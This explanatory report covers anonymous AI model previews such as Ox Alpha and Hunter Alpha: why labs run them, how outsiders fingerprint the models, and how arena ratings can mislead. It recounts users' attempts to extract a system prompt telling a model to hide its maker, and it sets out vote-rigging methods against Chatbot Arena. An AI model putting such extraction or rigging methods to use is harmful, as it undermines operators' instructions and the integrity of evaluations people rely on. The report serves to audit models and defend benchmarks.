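Z.ai gave a more modest reason than Atallah did. It said it had tested Ox Alpha anonymously to collect broad and professional feedback from users, according to Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026). The rest of the statement, as Eastmoney reported it, covers traffic and chips and doesn't describe the feedback.

Labs still have strong reasons to want real usage data. A standard test can show that a model solves set problems, but a lab also wants to know whether the model gets stuck in a large, untidy codebase, calls tools correctly, or forgets the original goal after two hours. According to 极客公园, data from a free period can also help a lab decide whom to sell the model to, what to charge and which abilities to develop further.

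Hunter Alpha supplied a lot of this material, processing more than 160 billion tokens in its first five days. Reuters reported that much of the traffic came from programming tools and from agent software such as OpenClaw, which lets a model plan a task and operate other programs. According to Hunter Alpha's listing, the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model.

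Xiaomi could have collected the same kind of logs without secrecy by offering a free preview under its own name. At most, a code name can draw in people who would have ignored Xiaomi, or stop people from tailoring their requests to what they believe Xiaomi's models do well.

The short tests also limit what a lab can do with the data before launch. Z.ai acknowledged Pony Alpha as its own after five days and Ox Alpha after six. In that time a lab can fix a fault in how the model calls tools, change a default setting or reconsider a price, but it can hardly retrain a large model. Ox Alpha's terms ruled out training on users' prompts anyway. Feedback from a preview this late is therefore likely to help the service and the next model more than the model being tested. Quasar Alpha was different because OpenAI tested more than one early version of GPT-4.1 and could still choose between them.

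### A trial of the servers

Z.ai gave the most detail about its servers. It said that during the week of the test, it used a large cluster of Chinese chips to serve heavy traffic for the first time. The cluster had more than 100,000 chips, as 龙 reported from Z.ai's technical documentation. Each chip had limited memory and read from it slowly, which made very long inputs difficult to handle.

To deal with this, Z.ai divided the work among three groups of chips. One converts images and video into a form the model can use, another reads the user's prompt, and a third writes the answer token by token. Z.ai can enlarge each group separately. If thousands of coding tools send long files at once, for example, it can assign more chips to reading without taking any from the group writing answers.

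Z.ai said the finished system performed three times as well as its first version on the same hardware. It also said the cost per token had reached that of mainstream Nvidia chips. But Yicai Global noted the company had not disclosed which chips it used. Without the chip model, its price and the Nvidia product used for comparison, outsiders can't check the cost claim.

Of the reasons for testing models anonymously, Ox Alpha provides the best evidence for server testing. Engineers can simulate traffic, but they have trouble predicting how people will use a model that has a million-token limit and is free for a week. The test showed that the cluster could carry an average of about 11 trillion tokens a day, but not that it could carry 100 trillion.

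The researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to collect 87 usable answers from Ox Alpha for a reasoning test, because many returned errors or nothing. Batzoglou could not tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it was at fault, according to 极客公园. Z.ai could compare its own server logs with OpenRouter's, but a tester outside both companies sees only the failed request.

Users also complained about speed. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, lists slow output among the early complaints about GLM-5.3-Flash. One user of Union Alpha called it "extremely slow" in a post that AI前线 translated into Chinese. Overloaded servers could explain both complaints, but so could a model that is slow by design or a provider running it on cheap hardware.

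A company can also load-test its servers under its own name, since free access is what attracts the traffic. A code name protects the lab's reputation if the servers fail. This protection probably mattered to Z.ai, which sells access to other models and was testing unfamiliar hardware in public. An outage would at first have been linked only to "Ox Alpha", and Z.ai could then have decided whether to acknowledge the model as its own.

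### Publicity

Anonymous testing brings labs plenty of publicity, though they seldom give that as a reason for doing it. OpenRouter's decision not to name Ox Alpha's developer "drew a significant amount of industry attention", according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). 极客公园 argued that anonymity is a form of marketing when used in the right channel, and AI前线 described anonymous tests as a new way to build anticipation for a release.

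Testing a model anonymously gives the press at least two stories, one when the model appears and another when its maker claims it. In between, developers run tests, compare clues and argue about who made it, and every post advertises the model. Z.ai's code name may also have been a joke. Chinese developers called the model "牛来" ("Niu Lai", roughly "the ox is coming"), which was also the title of a film then popular in China, and 龙 reported that the film had inspired the name.

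Google's nano-banana shows how valuable a code name can become. The image editor appeared in the arena in August 2025, and Google released it on August 26 as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By then the public had taken to the code name, and Google adopted it, calling the next version Nano Banana Pro.

Z.ai's shares rose more than 12% in Hong Kong after Ox Alpha's reveal, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. The secrecy may have contributed, but investors also learned at the same time that the model was cheap, that its weights were open, and that Z.ai claimed Chinese chips could do the work of Nvidia's. The shares had risen far more after an earlier release, GLM-5.2, gaining as much as 48% in one morning, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. A new Z.ai model can move the price a long way by itself, so the 12% rise is weak evidence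 about the value of a code name.

Z.ai's two tests suggest that traffic is also a poor measure of curiosity. Pony Alpha, which was also free and anonymous, processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Users wondered whether it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude. Six months later, Ox Alpha averaged more than 250 times as many tokens per day. Secrecy can't explain the difference, since both tests were secret. Better explanations are Ox Alpha's near-unlimited quota, its context window, which was five times as long, and the spread of coding agents.

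Developers also had a financial reason to switch that month, because several Chinese labs had just raised their prices. DeepSeek raised its price for V4 Flash output from 2 yuan per million tokens to 4.5, or 9 at busy times, and the model's use on OpenCode fell by half, according to 龙. Some of the model's users were presumably looking for a cheaper one when a free model arrived.

The publicity was not very expensive. At GLM-5.3-Flash's launch price of $0.15 per million input tokens, 66 trillion tokens would have earned Z.ai about $10 million. The true figure depends on how many were output tokens, which cost more, and how many were repeated input, which Z.ai discounts. In return, Z.ai got a test of its servers, a week of usage data and coverage in several languages.

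### Customers abroad

Several Chinese labs have introduced models anonymously to developers outside China. In the view of 极客公园, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models already had a following abroad, but many developers had heard of the other Chinese labs without using their products. A mysterious free model with a long context is more tempting than one with an unfamiliar company name. It is also easy to try on OpenRouter or OpenCode, because developers only have to select it in software they already use.

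Z.ai, Xiaomi, Ant Group, MiniMax and Alibaba all chose American-based hosts for their previews, which fits this explanation for the secrecy. Z.ai also meant GLM-5.3-Flash's low price to attract international developers, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. But the explanation comes from journalists, and Z.ai's announcement, as carried by Eastmoney, mentions only feedback.

Market entry can't be the whole explanation, because American labs did the same thing first, on an American platform, even though American programmers already knew them. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as Quasar Alpha, and xAI tested Grok 4.1 Fast as Sherlock Alpha, according to Hugging Face.

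The best evidence of success abroad would be how many foreign developers kept using a model once they knew who made it and had to pay for it. Early figures for GLM-5.3-Flash could not show this because OpenRouter still offered a free version with a limit on requests (*GLM 5.3 Flash*, 2026), and Z.ai halved its prices for the first two weeks.

Hiding a model's maker also hides the maker's country. Some companies do not allow staff to send code to providers in China, and others avoid American ones. Staff at these companies could be sure of following the rules only by not using Ox Alpha. A lab that expects such rules to exclude it gains users by staying anonymous, though it might lose them after the reveal.

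### Objections and replies

Critics accept that the labs learn something but object to how much of the burden falls on users, who have to work out who made the model, test it, compare conflicting data terms and put up with failures. 极客公园 said that Ox Alpha's users were also doing the jobs of journalists, analysts and test engineers.

The uncertainty about data drew the sharpest complaints. The full headline of Riley (2026), *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, adds "or where the code goes". The Next Web said users were giving up information in exchange for free access, and advised European businesses to try the model "with nothing that matters". It objected to these terms but called a stealth launch a legitimate way to measure a model before announcing it. The same doubt arose later about Union Alpha. OpenCode had promised that the provider would keep no data, but according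 to OpenRouter's listing, the provider may retain prompts and answers.

Large companies can rarely take part. 极客公园 cites a developer on Reddit who said that internal rules cover a company's test questions, code and business data, and that a stealth model may be gone by the time anyone approves its use. The "broad" feedback Z.ai wanted therefore comes mostly from individuals and small teams. Z.ai would have heard much less from banks and hospitals, which have some of the strictest requirements.

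The missing name can also cause confusion after a test. *Z.ai*, from the catalog Best AI Roundup, lists a model called Owl Alpha with "openrouter" where other entries have the maker, so a reader could easily mistake OpenRouter, the gateway, for the developer.

Platforms answer such complaints mostly in their terms. OpenRouter can fairly reject a charge of deception, since anyone who reads its listings knows that the provider is anonymous and may keep prompts. The notice is less useful to people who need to know who holds their data.

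The only reason Z.ai has given is that it wanted wide feedback before the official release. Other companies have given no reason. While developers were attributing Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek, Reuters asked DeepSeek and OpenRouter for comment, and neither replied. OpenRouter may have been obliged to keep Xiaomi's role confidential, but DeepSeek could have denied the rumor.

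## How outsiders identify an anonymous model

When neither the maker nor the host will name a model, outsiders have to identify it from what the service sends back. The most useful clues are those that the lab can't easily change and that few other labs share.

Identifying a model can also mean different things. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, distinguishes the family (such as GLM), the version line (GLM-5.3), the variant (GLM-5.3-Flash) and the exact checkpoint. Outsiders can often identify the family but hardly ever the checkpoint. Even knowing the checkpoint would not reveal which company is receiving users' data, because one company can run another's model.

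### Asking the model

The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, sent the question "What model are you and who made you?" to a range of models through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. Most gave a true or nearly true answer; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, called itself version 3.7. But LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, identified itself as Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 identified itself as Claude, and Microsoft's WizardLM-2 identified itself as both Meta's LLaMA and Claude in the same reply. Anyone who got the Gemini answer while LongCat-2.0 was an anonymous preview, which Xi reports it once was under the name Owl, would have suspected Google.

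A single instruction can also change what a model calls itself. When Świstak told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to introduce themselves as "super-llm", both did. Ox Alpha had a similar instruction, and Xi counts about 300 attempts by users to get past it, none of which produced a credible answer. DEJAN got the model to call itself GLM, so Xi either missed that test or did not find it convincing. After the reveal, the public versions of the model readily named Z.ai.

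Asking a model who made it works better when nobody has told it to hide the answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, matched 64 unreleased models there to ten companies by asking the models who they were. It could not place another 14, including "pineapple" and "anonymous-engine-1". Because the study relied on the models' answers, it would have assigned a model to the wrong company if the model named the wrong maker, as LongCat did.

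### Writing style

A lab can hide a model's name more easily than its habits of wording and layout, which other language models can now recognize. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But these are three of the best-known labs, and Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much of an author's writing the model saw in training. A model from a little-known company like Unbiased, which made Union Alpha, would presumably be much harder to identify.

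Writing style can distinguish even closely related models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) detected differences among models trained on another model's output, and among lightly adapted versions of the same base model. Paraphrasing the texts weakened these differences, but a substantial part remained.

People who tested Ox Alpha used simpler measures. DEJAN used file compression, which saves space by storing repeated phrases only once, so two texts with similar wording shrink more when compressed together than two unrelated texts do. By this measure, Ox Alpha's writing was closest to GLM's. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that the developer Ben Davis counted emoji. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 per thousand characters, similar to GLM and Qwen, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. The emoji count is weak evidence because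 it doesn't distinguish Z.ai's GLM from Alibaba's Qwen, and a lab could remove the clue by telling its model not to use emoji.

A model's style also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model continue conversations that another had begun, and found that the second model imitated the first. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's score for detecting the switch fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Testers can limit this imitation by starting a new conversation for each question and not pasting in another chatbot's answers.

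LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends questions chosen to bring out differences between models. It then estimates how likely each answer would be from each model in a reference set, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). Xi reports that LLMmap uses eight questions and has identified more than 95% of answers correctly across 42 models. But its reference models date from before July 2024 and include almost no Chinese ones.

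Xi sent the eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, three times each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the answer changed between identical requests, and Xi found nothing in the answers that separated the two versions. This is a problem for tracing previews, because a new model is never in the reference set and the tool can at best find an older relative.

### Knowledge cutoffs and specifications

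A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. Testers can ask the model for the date, or ask about events from successive months and see where its knowledge stops. In March 2026, many developers mistook Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek's V4 because the cutoff and specifications matched.

Hunter Alpha's replies to Reuters described it as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, with training data up to May 2025. Its listing put its size at a trillion weights. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was "probably the strongest signal" because it is hard to disguise. Xiaomi's release material later described Hunter Alpha as "an early anonymous version" of MiMo-V2-Pro, according to Xi.

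The clues fit other labs as well as DeepSeek. Several labs may stop collecting data in the same month, and long context windows are common. By August 2026, 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog had a window of exactly 1,048,576 tokens, as Hunter Alpha did. Developers were also comparing Hunter Alpha with V4 specifications that were only rumors at the time.

One developer's tests of Ox Alpha's knowledge pointed to GLM-5, which was the right family but an older version. Xi therefore ranks knowledge cutoffs below token counts and specifications as evidence of a model's identity.

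Specifications are more useful when testers combine several exact values and compare them with those of existing models. Xi started with the 48 models that shared Ox Alpha's context window. Six of them also had its output limit of 131,072 tokens, and three of those had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and a listing for the latest GLM. Xi then filtered by input type, which left one entry. It was presumably Ox Alpha itself, because GLM-5.3 accepted only text, while Ox Alpha also took images and video.

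A lab can change the specifications before launch. The finished GLM-5.3-Flash had a context window of 1,310,720 tokens, a quarter larger than the preview's, so testers need archived copies of the original listing. Xi also checked ten earlier previews whose makers were known. The listed context window matched the official one in seven cases, differed by about 0.1% in two and differed substantially in one. This suggests that labs mostly list true specifications, but it doesn't show how often an outsider could use them to identify the right lab.

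### Counting tokens

Token counts are better evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes. When a developer sends a text, the service usually reports how many tokens, or pieces, the text was split into. Labs that publish a model's weights normally also publish its tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Anyone can then run the same text through that tokenizer and compare the counts.

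The reported number also includes hidden text, such as the system prompt that told Ox Alpha to conceal its maker. Testers can remove this part by subtraction. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. The tester sends a short base prompt, and the service reports 80 tokens.
2. The tester sends it again with a probe, such as a long chemical name, on a new line. The service reports 91.
3. Both requests contained the same hidden text, so the added line accounts for 11 tokens.
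4. On the tester's computer, vocabularies A and C cut that line into 11 pieces, and vocabulary B cuts it into 14. This rules out B.

Another probe, perhaps a sentence in Thai, might then distinguish A from C. Each further probe makes it less likely that the wrong vocabulary fits by chance.

Xi used a version of this test that needs no vocabulary file, sending the same prompt to the anonymous model and a known one and subtracting one reported token count from the other. Each count includes the prompt and any hidden text the service puts before it. If both services use the same tokenizer, the prompt adds the same number of tokens to each count. The difference between the counts is then the difference between the hidden texts' token counts, which is the same for every prompt.

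The token count for the same text was always 75 higher on Ox Alpha than on GLM-5.3. Xi found the same gap with GLM-5.3-Flash after the reveal. The count for a short English question fell from 102 on Ox Alpha to 27 on GLM-5.3-Flash, and the count for a long English text fell from 197 to 122. The 56-word system prompt that DEJAN extracted could account for most of the difference.

With short prompts alone, Xi would have had three false matches:

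| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Gap on three short prompts | Gap on a set of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

The counts must also be stable. In another run, Ox Alpha's reported token count for one prompt changed from 105 to 20, so Xi left that prompt out. The test also could not distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, because they share a tokenizer.

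Other testers also found the gap of 75. Davis saw it on all 25 of his prompts, according to 李. An earlier tester had reported it after more than 600 requests, but the test doesn't need that many. Xi's whole audit took roughly 100 calls, which would have cost a few cents at GLM-5.3-Flash's normal price.

A mismatch is less informative than a match. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) compared pairs of models on 30 texts, including code, emoji and Chinese. For each pair, it found the most common difference in token counts and calculated the share of texts with that difference. On the first 12 pairs, a cutoff of 72.5% separated every same-family pair from the unrelated pairs.

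Chen then applied this cutoff to 12 new pairs. Six did not produce enough data, mostly because services limited the number of requests or left out the token counts. Four of the other six paired models from the same family, and the test missed two of those. For DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, the most common gap appeared in only 43% of texts. Chen could not tell whether the tokenizers differed or the services wrapped the text differently.

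Umur Ozkul doubted that Hunter Alpha was a DeepSeek model, partly because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models. But two DeepSeek models can also differ in their token counts, so such a mismatch could not have ruled DeepSeek out.

### Image and video costs

Models that accept images and video turn them into tokens too, and the number of tokens depends on choices such as how many frames to use and how much detail to keep. Davis sent Ox Alpha four sets of test clips, and each used exactly as many tokens as it did on Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo. Both models used about 147 tokens per second of video, whatever the frame rate, and the count rose with the resolution of each frame.

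李 reports that this was Davis's strongest evidence. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max counted video differently. So did an older Z.ai model, GLM-4.6V, which meant the test could separate generations within one family. Ox Alpha also rejected audio, as GLM-5V did, while MiMo v2.5 accepted it. This was evidence against some developers' suspicion that Ox Alpha came from Xiaomi.

By August 21, the day after Ox Alpha appeared, Davis was "99% certain" that it belonged to the GLM-5 series. He was right, but he overestimated its size. Ox Alpha wrote at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, so he guessed that it was about as large, with 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active for each token. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, 18 billion of them active. Speed is a poor guide to size because it also depends on the chips, the software and how busy the servers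 are.

### From the model family to the company

Matching token counts showed that Ox Alpha was related to GLM, but not that Z.ai was running it. Companies often fine-tune open models, which means training them further for their own purposes. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) points out that a fine-tuned model keeps the original model's vocabulary. Any company could have downloaded GLM-5.2, fine-tuned it and offered it as Ox Alpha, and the token counts would still have matched.

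Labs can also reuse a tokenizer without the rest of the model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) lists tokenizers, along with weights and training data, among the parts a model can inherit from other organizations. Such reuse might explain a rival theory about Ox Alpha, based on what Riley describes as one reading of its token counts, which pointed to OpenAI's cl100k_base encoding. If Z.ai had built its vocabulary partly on OpenAI's, some probes would fit both tokenizers.

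To find the company, testers have to examine the servers. They can send a faulty request, such as one missing a required field, and look at the error that comes back, because companies word, number and arrange their errors differently. The best comparison uses the same weights on two hosts, here Z.ai's own service and an unrelated company that also offers the GLM model. Token counts should match on both, so testers compare the errors. If the anonymous model's errors match only Z.ai's, it is probably running on Z.ai's servers. If they match only the other company's, that company may be running a model it did not make.

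The developer unclecode built modelprint, a tool that combines both kinds of evidence. It sends nine probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley reports that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on all four token-count probes but only two of the other five. No other lab's best candidate matched more than two of the token counts. The evidence for a shared tokenizer was therefore much stronger than the evidence for shared servers. In the tool's documentation, unclecode warns that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

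Gateways can rewrite error messages, as OpenRouter did for Quasar Alpha, but the servers also leave traces in the model's text. Chips and software differ slightly in how they round numbers, which sometimes changes a word in the answer. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used such changes to identify the software and the type of hardware behind a model. They consider this kind of identification very hard to prevent. But many companies use the same chips and software, so the method would identify a company only if its setup were unusual.

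A dishonest host could also fake the token counts. Xi tested this by running a Kimi model behind a service that reported the counts GLM-5.3 would have given. The fake passed the token test, but when the model was asked what it was, its reply named Kimi. Asking a model who made it is therefore still a useful check on stronger methods, and testers should investigate when the results conflict.

Xi traced Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line on August 23, three days before Z.ai confirmed the model was its own. The evidence for that date is Xi's own logs. Ox Alpha is the only preview on which Xi tested the full method before a reveal. Xi now recommends publishing a hash of the prediction in advance, which is a short code computed from the file that lets the author prove later that the text hasn't changed.

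Some models remain unidentified, such as Big Pickle, which had been on OpenCode for more than nine months by late August 2026 without its maker becoming known. Its 200,000-token context window suggested it was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, but Xi had only low to medium confidence because OpenCode did not provide usable token counts. Hosts could deliberately hide these counts to protect a maker's identity, at least for free models, where users have no bill to check.

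### Recognizing arena models and rigging votes

If arena voters can recognize a model despite its hidden name, they can vote for it every time it appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so a cheater can't ask the model for its name and has to recognize it from an ordinary answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) treats identification as a yes-or-no question of whether the target model wrote a given answer. It assumes the attacker knows which models are in the arena and can use each of them elsewhere. The attacker can then collect answers to the same prompts from the target and its rivals, and train a classifier to tell the target's answers from the others. In the arena, the attacker enters one of those prompts and runs the classifier on the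 two replies.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) adds a rule for whether the attacker, having guessed both models, should choose one, declare a tie or abstain. In the simplest strategy, the attacker acts only when the target appears. In an arena with many models, that may be rare, so most of the attacker's battles are wasted. The "omnipresent" strategy uses the other battles too. An arena calculates its ratings from all the votes together, so a vote against a close rival can raise the target's ranking even when the target is not in that battle.

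Arenas can't stop people from recognizing a model's style, but they can make rigging harder by requiring voters to log in, limiting the number of votes per person and looking for accounts that nearly always favor the same model. An attacker with enough accounts could still get around these measures, especially by voting honestly in most battles.

Code-named models are harder for outsiders to target. If a model is available only in an arena's battle mode, outsiders can't freely collect its answers to train a classifier. They can if the model also runs on a gateway. The maker has the most to gain from a high score and is also best able to recognize the model, because it has full access in either case.

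## How to read scores from anonymous tests

A score for an unnamed model can mislead people even if nobody rigged the voting. The lab may have tested many versions and published only the best result, the test may have been too small, or the lab may later sell a different version. These errors can be costly. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were using the arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

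### How votes become a rating

In an arena battle, visitors can choose the better answer, call it a tie, or say that both answers are bad. Arena ranks the AI models using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. The formula gives each AI model a number for its strength, and the difference between two models' numbers determines how likely one is to beat the other. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would overrate those that mostly met weak opponents.

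Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use this formula, in which a and b are the strengths of models A and B, and e is about 2.718:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The arena multiplies each strength by about 174 and adds a constant to get the rating on its leaderboard. In rating points, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,250 and model B has 1,200. B's rating minus A's, divided by 400, is −0.125, and 10 to the power of −0.125 is about 0.75. The probability that A wins a battle is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 57%. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead wins only 51%.

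The arena's software estimates the models' strengths by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that have never been paired. If A wins two battles for every one it loses to B, and B wins three for every two it loses to C, the formula multiplies the odds (2/1 × 3/2) and predicts that A will win three battles for every one it loses to C. An anonymous model can therefore get a rating after battles against only some of its rivals.

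Luck affects every rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* derives a rule of thumb that the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 11 points with 1,000 votes and about 6 with 3,000. The true rating should lie within two standard errors of the published one about 95% of the time. The rule assumes evenly matched opponents, so the real margin may be wider.

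Chiang and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by ranking one model below another only when their margins of error do not overlap. Several models can therefore share first place, so a model reported in the news as leading by four points may be tied for first.

Voters also favor answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In May 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that in one kind of battle voters favored the answer on the left. Arena added a term for position to the formula so that the model on the left no longer gets credit for those extra wins.

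Even a precise rating reflects only the kinds of prompts that visitors submit. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and prompts averaged 95 tokens. A high rating on such short exchanges is weak evidence that a model can work on a large software project for hours.

### Why the best of many tests scores too high

Suppose a lab enters the same model ten times under ten code names. Each copy has a true rating of 1,200 and gets 1,000 votes. Some copies will score above 1,200 because their voters happen to be generous, and others will score below it. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1,217. If the lab publishes only that score, it gains about 17 points without improving the model, even though each test was fair.

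The size of this gain depends on the number of tests and the number of votes in each. The following figures assume identical models and errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

| Copies tested | Average gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
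| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the best of several scores is too high on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Let F be the probability that one test gives a score of at most x. The best of N scores is at most x only if all N are, which has probability F^N. If F is 0.9, for example, the best of ten scores exceeds x about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single score.

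Each extra test adds less to the gain. Testing ten copies instead of one adds 1.5 standard errors, and testing 50 adds only another 0.7. More votes reduce the gain, because four times as many votes halve the standard error.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The study appeared in April 2025 and accused a few large companies of choosing their best results in this way. Its authors came from the AI company Cohere and several universities and research institutes. Some had a stake in the findings, because they had entered Cohere's models in the arena and suspected that it was showing those models less often than competitors' models.

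They combined records of about two million battles with the leaderboard's history, which covered 243 public models from 42 providers. The arena removed private tests from its published data, so to find those tests they wrote a program that visited the arena from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles.

The program found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from university labs. Meta ran its tests shortly before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 models in the arena's separate section for images, for a total of 43. These counts are probably too low because the program saw only a small sample of battles, although a few models may also have named the wrong maker.

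The study's figures for the benefit of private testing are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from simulations of variants that differ in quality. For 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, the appendix gives a gain of about 18 points.

The 100-point figure is hard to believe. To gain that much from ten variants, a lab would need their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is wide for the final candidates from one project. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of only about 27.

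The Leaderboard Illusion also reports a live test from March 2025, in which the arena received two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without being told they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points for each copy, so luck easily explains the gap. On a crowded leaderboard, that much luck can move a model past several rivals.

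Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Given their margins of error, two equally good models would differ by this much only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, although, according to the study, these scores were chosen from the extreme ends to illustrate the gap.

Private tests also provide labs with data. A company that runs its own model receives every question that arena visitors send to that model, whereas a company whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data. The more variants a company enters, the more questions it collects. Cohere's share of the arena's questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

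Judging by the number of battles, the study estimated who had received the arena's data:

| Recipient | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All other makers of closed models | 21.8% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 models with standard open-source licenses together | 8.9% |

These questions are useful to a lab partly because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A lab with a large sample from one month can therefore prepare its next model for some of the following month's questions.

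To measure how much the data could help, the authors trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the arena, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

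The last result is 112% higher than the first, which is the study's headline figure. In absolute terms, the model went from losing most comparisons with Llama to matching it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. The extra training had improved the model's performance on arena questions but not its general knowledge.

Finally, the study found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results even if visitors later start asking different kinds of questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. This can affect a new anonymous model too, because its rating depends on its opponents' ratings.

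"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the arena publish every private score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. It also recommends showing models more evenly and listing every retired model.

### The arena operators' reply

The arena, then called LMArena, agreed to some changes but disputed most of the findings. Its strongest criticism was of the simulated 100-point gain. Its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, pointed out that the original simulation had drawn ratings at random from a bell curve instead of simulating votes. The study's researchers had chosen the width of the curve themselves, and that width determined the result. The study's revised text describes a simulation that does use battles and the Bradley-Terry formula.

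LMArena's *Our Response to "The Leaderboard Illusion" Writeup* puts the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests of identical models with 3,000 votes each. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18 for the same case, but uses an approximation that overestimates the effect. The exact calculation gives 14, so the two sides nearly agree on this case.

LMArena and the study's researchers disagree about models that really differ. LMArena argued that if a lab tests several versions and picks a better one, it deserves the higher score, and that helping labs find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that it was unrealistic to assume the versions were identical, because they often differ in ability.

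Suppose a lab tests 50 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and about four are luck. The winner's score is therefore a fair guide to how much visitors will like that version, but a poor guide to which lab makes better models, because a rival with one entry could not pick the best of 50.

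LMArena also said, correctly, that the scores of the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. The study's revised text gives the margins.

LMArena responded to the charge of favoritism by saying that any company could test as many private models as its system could handle. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine of them, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that all companies could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear and that a small lab might not have known to ask.

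The dispute over data was partly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The operators acknowledged showing the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

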